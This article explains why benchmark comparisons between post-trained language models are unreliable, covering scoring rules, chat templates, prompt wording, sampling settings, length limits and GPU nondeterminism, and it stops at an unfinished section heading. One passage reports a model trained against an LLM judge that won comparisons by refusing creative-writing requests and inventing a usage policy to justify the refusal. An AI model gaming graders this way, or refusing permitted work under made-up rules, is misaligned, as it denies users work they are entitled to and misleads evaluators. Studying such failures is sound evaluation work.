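# Why benchmark comparisons between post-trained language models are unreliable: evaluation variance, contamination and judge dependence

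## What it means to say that one post-trained model beats another

A large language model is a program that continues text by producing one likely token (a word or a piece of one) after another. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and its purpose is to make the model follow instructions, reason or behave acceptably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from 2024, named George W. Bush and went on to discuss executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B answered in two sentences.

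Developers combine several kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers and learns the form of a question and a reply. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Developers can train a separate reward model on those pairs and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score well, or they can train the language model directly on the pairs. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if, say, the final number matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

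Each of these produces a checkpoint, one saved set of weights, and nobody can tell whether the training helped by looking at billions of weights. So developers run the checkpoint on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its score with that of a baseline. For example, when the Allen Institute for AI redid only the post-training of its small open model OLMoE, the average over a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert tells students in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that developers inside a laboratory use such scores to choose which data mix and which checkpoint to keep. Papers and product announcements use them as evidence that one model beats another.

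### Three ways of scoring

Some benchmarks have answers that a program can check, such as a number, a formula, or code that must pass tests. For maths, the usual procedure is to extract the final answer and compare it with the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this procedure simple but brittle, because a model can solve the problem and write the answer in an unexpected form.

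On a multiple-choice benchmark, an evaluator can either compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, which involves no sampling, or let the model write an answer and look for the chosen letter. The first method is common for base models, which often fail to answer in a clean format, while the second is standard after post-training.

Open-ended requests, such as for a letter or advice, have no reference answer, so another language model, called an LLM judge, grades the answers or picks the better of two. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge picks one model's answer over another's.

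The choice of scoring can determine which model wins. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, post-trained one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several ways and evaluated every checkpoint on all three kinds of test. One run used RLVR on competition maths, and another used a reward model on chat prompts, without reference answers.

| Test | Scoring | RLVR on maths | Reward model on chat |
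|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | checkable answer | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | multiple choice | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | LLM judge, win rate | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The two checkpoints differ by three questions on the 500 maths problems and by more than thirty points in the judge's evaluation, so we can't say which of them is better without naming the test.

### From one question to a score

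Take a school-maths question: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more, so how many does it have?

1. **Prompt.** The evaluation program adds an instruction, perhaps to put the final answer in a box, and wraps everything in the chat template, the special tokens and layout in which a post-trained model expects a conversation.
2. **Generation.** The inference engine, the software that runs the model, produces the answer token by token. The temperature setting controls how random each choice is. Generation ends when the model emits a stop token or the text reaches a length limit.
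3. **Extraction.** A rule picks the final answer out of the text. Suppose the text ends "so it has 9 apples, 14 fewer than before". A rule that takes the last number returns 14. A rule that looks for a box returns nothing.
4. **Marking.** The program compares the extracted answer with the reference, 9, and gives 1 or 0. Whether "9.0" or "nine" counts depends on how strict the comparison is.
5. **Averaging.** The mark joins the marks for other samples and other questions.

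In this example the model did the sum correctly and scored zero. The length limit can have the same effect, because a model that reasons at length before answering gets no credit if the limit cuts it off while it is still reasoning (Verma, *What Broke & Why*, 2026). For this reason, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) recommends reading a result as the statement that this checkpoint, measured along this path, produced this score, rather than as a bare number.

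The averaging needs exact terms. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one sampled answer to question $i$ is right. Over $N$ questions, pass@1 is the mean of those chances. Nobody can observe $p_i$ directly, so evaluators draw $k$ answers to each question, count the $c_i$ correct ones and report avg@k as an estimate:

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{avg@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{k}.$$

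Here are two invented models on a three-question benchmark, with four samples per question:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | avg@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58% |

Suppose these fractions happen to equal the true chances, so that B really is better. Now run each model only once per question. B comes out ahead about 40% of the time, the two tie about 41% of the time, and A, the weaker model, wins about 20% of the time. (The similar-looking pass@k is a different quantity, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. On these samples it gives A 67% and B 100% at $k=4$.)

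A published "pass@1" score may be based on one sample per problem or on many. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the reported scores of about twenty open models on AIME 2024, a US contest with 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score. The number of samples per problem ranged from 1 to 64, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the length limit from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

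### What an observed gap contains

The gap between the scores of models A and B is a sum:

$$\text{observed gap}=\text{true difference}+\text{bias}_{\text{treatment}}+\text{bias}_{\text{contamination}}+\text{bias}_{\text{judge}}+\text{noise}.$$

The true difference is the gap in pass@1 that the models would show under the conditions the claim covers, on questions absent from both models' training data, with every answer graded accurately. Treatment bias arises when the prompt, length limit, software or extraction rule suits one model better. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, distorts the comparison when it helps one model more than the other. Judge bias arises when the grader favours one model's answers. Noise is the part of the measured gap that would change if someone drew new answers or new questions. The measured gap can be written as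 the sum of these five parts, but they can interact (a memorised question may help only when the prompt keeps its original wording), so the size of each can't be worked out from the total.

Every bias term is a difference between what happens to A and what happens to B. An error that moves both scores by the same amount cancels. But equal error *rates* do not guarantee that, as an identity in Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, makes clear. Say a grader passes a share $\alpha$ of a model's wrong answers and fails a share $\beta$ of its right ones. If the model's true success rate is $p$, its score shifts by

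$$b=\alpha(1-p)-\beta p,$$

and the reported gap is off by exactly $b_A-b_B$. Let the grader err 10% of the time in both directions, for both models, with true success rates of 80% and 60%. The scores become 74% and 58%, and a 20-point lead has shrunk to 16. Crayton's own data compare prompts given to the same models, but the algebra carries over. In one of those comparisons an automatic grader that looked good overall reported a difference of 9.3 points where a stronger reference grader found 2.3. The reference was itself a language model, so the smaller figure is not the last word either.

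Treatment bias can remain even when settings are identical, because a shared prompt can fit one model badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, therefore says that marking should always be the same for all models. It allows prompts and generation settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, but evaluators then have to put equal effort into finding each model's best settings.

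Repeating the measurement reduces noise, because random errors in the gap average out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that shifts the gap in the same direction every time. Suppose A and B are equally good, but an ill-fitting prompt lowers B's score by 2 points. With a standard error of 3 points, a typical 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +8, which doesn't show that either model is better. With a hundred times the data, the standard error falls to 0.3 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6, which wrongly suggests that A is better. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make this objection to the practice of collecting more verdicts when a leaderboard's judges are in doubt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that on data from Chatbot Arena,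 a site where people vote between two models' answers, the usual 95% intervals contain the right value less often as the sample grows.

Resampling answers to the same questions reduces only what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. Data noise, which comes from the choice of questions in the benchmark, shrinks only when questions are added. Messing recommends also varying the judge or the prompt wording between repeats, which can average out some of the bias from those choices. Katoch and colleagues doubt that a vote among judges is enough, because the judges' biases may not cancel, so they estimate those biases explicitly.

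### The checkpoint, the skill and the training method

"A beats B" can mean that checkpoint A scores higher than checkpoint B on a particular test, that it is better at the skill the test is meant to measure, or that its training method is better. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and the two checkpoints from Yin and colleagues show how much more.

The RLVR checkpoint scored 0.6 points higher on MATH500, a difference of only three questions out of 500. To believe that it would score higher again, a reader needs the settings for both models, an estimate of the prediction noise, and a check that both models finished their answers and that the extraction rule worked on both models' answer formats.

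The claim that the RLVR checkpoint is better at mathematics covers more than the 500 questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The claim therefore needs an allowance for data noise and a check for contamination. It also needs construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. One sign of construct validity is agreement with other tests of the same skill. The other maths tests do not agree for this pair, so the results do not establish that the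 RLVR checkpoint is better at mathematics. It leads on AIME (14.3 to 11.7) but trails on OlympiadBench (41.3 to 43.6) and, barely, on Minerva (47.8 to 48.2).

The comparison with the base model is much better supported. RLVR raised MATH500 from 71.6% to 79.8%, and the other three maths tests rose too. When Yin and colleagues sorted the errors, they found that faulty reasoning had fallen by 7.0 points and badly formatted answers by 1.2, so most of the gain came from solving more problems. These results still support a claim about competition-style problems more directly than one about "mathematical reasoning", a mismatch that NIST lists among the open problems of AI measurement.

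The claim that RLVR is the better way to train for mathematics compares two methods, and the checkpoints are only samples of what those methods produce. The RLVR run and the chat run differ in their prompts as well as their reward, so a gap between them could come from either. Yin and colleagues therefore also trained with the reward model on the same maths prompts, holding the optimiser and the number of prompts fixed. That checkpoint reached 78.8% on MATH500. A verdict on the methods also needs equal tuning effort for the baseline, more than one base model, and several training seeds, since a second run of the same recipe gives a different checkpoint.

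### Why post-trained models are harder to compare

Before modern post-training, an evaluator could score a multiple-choice test from the model's probabilities and get practically the same number every time. A reasoning model samples a long chain of tokens before it answers, usually at a temperature above zero because it scores best there, and an early random choice can change the whole solution. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 reran their evaluations with the same setup and found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of them. Lambert concludes that a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases is noise.

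Post-training also teaches a model how to format its answers. NuminaMath, a popular maths training set, puts the final answer in a box, while MetaMath, another popular set, puts it after the words "The answer is". Training on either one prepares a model for tests that expect the same format. Some developers also reward the format directly during reinforcement learning. Part of a model's gain over its base model can therefore come from formatting, which is why it was useful to sort the errors above.

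The hardest problem is that developers can train towards the measurement itself. Laboratories tune their models against selected benchmarks, and Lambert notes that outsiders cannot know which public benchmarks a laboratory tuned against and which it kept for a final test. LLM judges are even easier to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, against an LLM judge until it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a different judge. It won by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and declaring the refusal appropriate.

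## Setting the prompt, the sampling and the answer length

An evaluator has to choose a chat template, the wording of the request, a rule for sampling tokens and a limit on answer length. A setting that suits one model can lower another's score by ten points or more, and readers can't see this effect from the published score.

### The chat template

A post-trained model has been trained on the special tokens of its chat template, but a base model may never have seen them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the template's effect on MATH500 results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. The "Instruct" versions are the developer's own post-trained models. In every run, the model generated the most likely token at each step.

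| Model | No template | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |

When every checkpoint is tested with the official template, post-training appears to add 32 points to each model. When each checkpoint is tested with whichever format gives it the higher score, the gain is 5 points for the general model and 11 for the maths model.

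Other templates can lower scores even more. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with the Qwen template and 0.0% with the DeepSeek-R1 paper's template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tagged blocks. But the same R1 template made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer the question instead of continuing it. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text. If so, the Qwen "base" models had already been through something close to supervised fine-tuning.

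For post-trained models the advice is mostly the reverse. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with a maths instruction inside the model's own chat template, with the template around the bare question, and with the bare question alone. Models did best with the first format, and dropping the template hurt instruction-tuned models in particular. The MATH500 figures above show almost no such loss, but in Wu and colleagues' results on the Minerva benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 27.1% with the template and 18.5% without it. One benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model performs well without its template.

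Printing the exact text that reaches the model and reading a few dozen answers can reveal a template problem. A model given the wrong template may continue writing the question or ignore the requested layout. Liu, Chen and colleagues automated part of this check by having another model label each output as an answer or a continuation. A baseline score near zero on problems that similar models solve can also signal a template problem. Running the baseline both with and without its template takes only one more run.

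### Instructions and worked examples

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that scores could depend heavily on formatting choices that don't change a question's meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt wordings, and attributed much of the sensitivity to the scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first scored the open models by the probabilities assigned to the options. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge scored the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For maths, careful rule-based scoring was about as stable as the judge.

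Their data also show that wording still matters. Human markers checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, and only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve prompts. The average score can stay steady while the wording changes which questions the model gets right, because gains and losses cancel. When the judge marked the answers, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA-Diamond under different wordings had an average correlation of only 0.50, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

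An instruction about the answer format can determine whether a model scores at all. *CoRE* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-Math models only the question, because they box their answers without being told to. It tells all other models to use a box, since they score near zero without that instruction. The instruction can also cause errors. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes models that, when told to answer with a box containing the word ANSWER, sometimes print that word instead of their answer. The paper therefore reports, alongside accuracy, how often an output has no box and how often it repeats the placeholder. Both rates take little computation, and if two models differ greatly in either one, the accuracy gap between them is partly due to format.

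Adding more instructions can make a model perform worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested several prompts on two small models with 30 cases per task. Stricter output rules helped both models extract structured data. But on a task that required answers with citations from retrieved documents, appending generic rules to the user's prompt reduced Qwen 2.5's passes from 26 to 9.

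A prompt may also contain worked examples, which makes it few-shot rather than zero-shot. Evaluators traditionally use few-shot prompts for base models, because the examples show what an answer should look like. On MATH500, Liu and colleagues measured 61.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four examples, 50.6% zero-shot with the Qwen template, and 69.0% with the bare question. A paper that uses the templated zero-shot score as its baseline therefore reports a gain 11 points larger than it would with the few-shot baseline, and about 18 points larger than with the bare question.

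For post-trained models, asking for reasoning tends to matter more than giving examples. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, starting from a standard zero-shot prompt in HELM, a public evaluation framework. The average score was 60.5% with that prompt, 66.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% when software also searched for the best examples and instructions. The search sometimes lowered scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, one optimiser's prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 68.5% to 56.5%.

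### When training has taught only the format

Suppose a base model solves 70% of a set of math problems but puts its answer in the required box only 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. Its score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Training that only teaches it to use the box every time raises the score to 70%, which looks like a 28-point gain in mathematics in a results table.

Wang, Yang and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for any answer the checking program could parse, right or wrong. Accuracy improved by about 29% on MATH500 and by about 11% on average across all their tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues had raised the same base model's MATH500 accuracy from 33.0% to 61.8% without any training, by removing the Qwen template.

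Format explained only part of the improvement in that experiment. Rewarding correct answers worked better than rewarding parseable ones, and some scores kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off. In Wu and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, reinforcement learning mostly brought the model up to the score it had already reached without a template before that training. They attribute much of that score to memorised problems.

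To separate the effect of the correctness reward from those of formatting and prompting, the evaluator can score the base model under its best prompt, plot the share of parseable answers next to accuracy during training, and add a run that rewards only the format. The gain over the format-only run estimates the correctness reward's contribution much better than the gain over a badly prompted base model.

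### Temperature and top-p

At each step a model assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token. A temperature $T$ above zero changes these to

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so a low temperature favours the likeliest tokens. Top-p then removes the unlikely ones. The sampler keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the rest and rescales.

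If four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 1, a sampler with top-p 0.9 keeps the first three. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and the same top-p keeps only the first two. Because temperature affects which tokens top-p keeps, a reader needs both settings to know how a model was sampled.

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature and top-p separately for nine reasoning models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the 40 contest problems of AMC 2023. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, changed a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p over the same range, with the temperature at 0.8, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs. Higher top-p generally raised scores without increasing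 that variation.

Part of these swings is noise. On the small contest sets, each setting's score was averaged over ten runs, and single runs had a standard deviation of at least 5 points, so each average has a standard error of at least about 1.6 points. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the best and worst of eleven settings would typically differ by about 5 points even if the choice of setting had no effect. The 15-point swing is far larger than that, unlike the 8-point swing.

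Trying many temperatures and reporting the best score also inflates the result, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then fixing them across tasks. The questions used for tuning should be separate from those used for the final score. Unlike a bad template, a poor temperature may not produce obviously faulty answers, so the practical check is to rerun both models at two or three temperatures and see whether their ranking changes.

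### Maximum answer length

The limit on answer length can cause the largest error, which is also the easiest to detect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma ran Qwen3-8B at temperature zero on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-maths word problems, and changed only the maximum number of new tokens.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Answers cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
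| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The last column is the truncation rate, the share of answers cut off by the limit. It is the diagnostic to ask for because a higher limit should leave finished answers unchanged, and so can add at most the truncation rate to the score. At 512 tokens, a higher limit could add at most 3.0 points, and doubling it added 1.1. Similarly, if model A leads model B by 4 points and the limit cut off 10% of B's answers, the limit alone could explain the lead.

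A truncated answer can still be scored as correct. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the answers were complete, but accuracy was 51.55%. So on at least a tenth of the questions, the extraction rule took the right number from an unfinished answer. A low truncation rate is therefore better evidence of an adequate limit than a good score is.

The same token limit restricts models more if they reason at greater length. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which writes out reasoning before the answer, and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the reasoning used them all and accuracy was 8.4%. Harder questions need far more tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs independent benchmarks, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond. It also found that some hosting companies cut answers off below the limit it had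 requested, so evaluators have to check the length of the returned answers as well as the limit they set.

Verma recommends choosing the token limit on held-out questions by raising it until truncation is near zero and the score has levelled off. A report should then give the limit, the spread of actual lengths, the truncation rate and the stopping conditions. A higher limit won't prevent every truncation, because models occasionally repeat a passage until they run out of tokens. A tight limit is a legitimate part of the test when the claim is explicitly about accuracy at a fixed cost.

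### Four versions of one benchmark

Public evaluators make these choices differently even for a simple test. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 science questions with four options each, which leaves little to decide beyond the prompt and the sampling. Epoch AI compared the defaults in four public code libraries:

| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Requested answer format | Default temperature |
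|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | yes | none | 0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | yes | letter on a labelled last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | no | the option's letter | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | no | letter on a labelled last line | 0.5 |

The libraries also differ in the system message, a general instruction placed before the user's question. Two send none, one always uses a message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and in simple-evals the message depends on the model.

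Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores matched independent runs, and it concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests. Large gaps between such models on these tests are therefore probably not due to the prompt. But GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions are too few to rule out an effect of two or three points, so a lead of that size still needs to be checked with matched settings.

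### Equal settings or the best settings for each model

Evaluators disagree about whether a fair comparison gives every model the same settings or gives each model the settings that suit it best.

The argument for identical settings is that only the model then changes. Most users also don't optimise their prompts, so handling ordinary ones well is arguably part of the skill being tested. Epoch AI warns that customising the setup for each model invites tuning towards the benchmark and makes direct comparison difficult. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, and found that giving one model its best prompt while the rest kept their defaults was enough to change its leaderboard rank. A developer who tunes only its own model creates the same imbalance.

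The argument against a shared prompt is that it can suit one model badly. Aali and colleagues found an example in MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 35.3%. The gap probably closed because o3 Mini, a reasoning model, works through the calculation anyway, while Claude needed to be told to. Asking Claude to reason step by step was enough to raise its score to 35.3%. The 13-point lead under HELM's prompt was therefore weak evidence of which model could do the calculations.

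Other evidence on this side is weaker than it looks. Aali and colleagues found that rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks, but they ran each setting only once, and some of the reversals are within the error intervals. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (*Optimization before Evaluation*, 2026) optimised prompts separately for five models from 2024 on eight tasks. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after averaged only 0.23, where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. But with five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau by 0.2, and they did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the results vary. Some of the ranking changes may come from models that were nearly tied.

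Whichever policy it follows, a report should state the tuning budget that each model received. Identical settings require no search per model, but the shared prompt may still favour one of them. If A's developers refined the prompt while working on A, only A has benefited from tuning. Taking the prompt from a third party, or fixing it before either model runs, avoids this. To find the best settings, Sadjoli and colleagues allowed 24 revisions of each prompt and tested each on up to 100 validation questions, for a total of up to 2,400 answers per model and task. One of the methods in Aali and colleagues' study tried 16 sets of examples on up to 100 questions, for a total of up to 1,600 answers. Both searches used questions from outside the final test.

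Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning, without any search, may give much of the benefit. It produced nearly all of the improvement in Aali and colleagues' averages. Using each model's own chat template, a length limit that lets every model finish, and a shared prompt that asks for reasoning would remove the worst mismatches while keeping the task the same.

Whether to use a shared prompt or tune the prompt for each model should depend on the claim being tested. Someone picking a model for a product needs tuned scores, because they will tune the prompt anyway. For a claim about everyday use, a sensible shared prompt is closer to real conditions. When the claim is that post-training improved a base model, identical settings can favor the new checkpoint, because training may have adapted it to the prompt. The base model then needs its own best settings, found with the same effort. Where the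 budget allows, reporting both scores is most informative, and a lead that appears only under the shared prompt should be reported as specific to that prompt.

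## Fixing the software and hardware around the model

Two evaluators can use the same checkpoint, prompt, temperature and length limit and still get different scores, because the inference engine and the hardware also influence which tokens the model generates. Rounding differences act mostly like noise, but hidden engine settings cause bias, and one such setting has lowered a model's score by more than ten points. For agents, which use tools over many steps, the program around the model can affect the score more than the choice between two good models.

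### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the engine always picks the most likely next token, which is called greedy decoding. Even so, the same prompt often produces different answers on different runs, because computers round numbers in their calculations.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many evaluators run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so anything between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers together first therefore gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.

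- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. A language model adds up thousands of numbers at each of many stages before it has a probability for the next token, and a small rounding difference can grow into a different answer in four steps:

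1. The engine processes several requests together in a batch. On a shared server, the size of the batch depends on how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment.
2. To use the GPU efficiently, the engine splits long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the batch size. The type and number of GPUs can change it too. The additions then happen in a different order, and the probabilities shift slightly.
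3. Usually the same token stays in front. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can swap them. In one pair of runs from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.
4. The model reads its own output as it writes, so after one different token the two runs are continuing different texts. A long chain of reasoning can end at a different answer.

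Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows how common this is. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

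Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel calculations on the GPU, where results are added in the order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the operations a language model uses to generate text don't depend on timing. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results, and it notes that an engine given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same output. On this account, the order changes because the batch changes. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues are also consistent with this explanation, since they deliberately changed the batch size and the GPUs.

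If batching causes the variation, an evaluator who reruns a benchmark on a private machine with the same batches may get the same score every time. The score can still be noisy, because a different batch size could have changed it.

### How much the scores change

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, which varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

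| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first entry is the paper's figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy". Because this is a standard deviation, the best and worst of the twelve configurations must have been at least 17 points apart. The variation is so large partly because AIME has only 30 problems, and partly because a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens on each, so there are many chances for near-ties. On MATH500 the same model's score varied by only about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere.

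Answer lengths varied even more. On AIME, the standard deviation of this model's answer length across the configurations was about 9,000 tokens, averaged over problems. One greedy run per model is therefore poor evidence that a new training method has shortened a model's reasoning.

Averaging over sampled answers removes most of the variation between configurations. At temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of the same model's AIME score across six configurations was 1.7 points when averaging 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points when averaging 64. With 64 answers, the standard deviation under FP32 was 0.7 points, no lower than under BF16, so the remaining variation was probably ordinary sampling noise. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many answers where the budget allows, and using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run.

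The share of answers whose text changes is a poor guide to how far a score will move, because a different text often gets the same mark. Verma tested three models on GSM8K with and without prefix caching, which avoids recomputing text that several prompts share. The text of 34% to 47% of the answers changed, but average accuracy moved by less than a point, which was within the variation between sets of questions. Between 1% and 2% of the questions went from right to wrong, and 1% to 3% went from wrong to right. Verma also swapped the attention backend, the code that carries out one of the model's main operations. This changed the text of 39% to 55% of the answers, whereas plain reruns of one of the models changed fewer than 1%.

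### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that they split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The engine runs more slowly because it can no longer pick the fastest split for each batch. The standard vLLM engine took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42.

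LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work to describe a deterministic mode for another engine, SGLang. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant operations slow down every request, including those that don't need to be repeatable, and propose a different method.

Higher precision instead lets the order of the additions vary but makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely swap the ranking of two tokens. In FP32, only 2.2% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged across the twelve configurations. FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory use with LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.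 An evaluator who wants results that others can reproduce on different GPUs has more reason to choose higher precision, because batch-invariant operations guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software.

Neither remedy makes a score more accurate. A repeatable greedy run resolves each near-tie the same way every time, but the choice is still arbitrary, and a slightly different prompt could reverse it. Verma distinguishes three standards of reproducibility: identical tokens, task results that stay within a stated tolerance, and averages that agree within their uncertainty. Tracing a bug requires identical tokens, but comparing two models requires only that averages agree. For that comparison, sampling more answers is usually a better use of compute than making one answer repeatable.

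### Hidden settings in the inference engine

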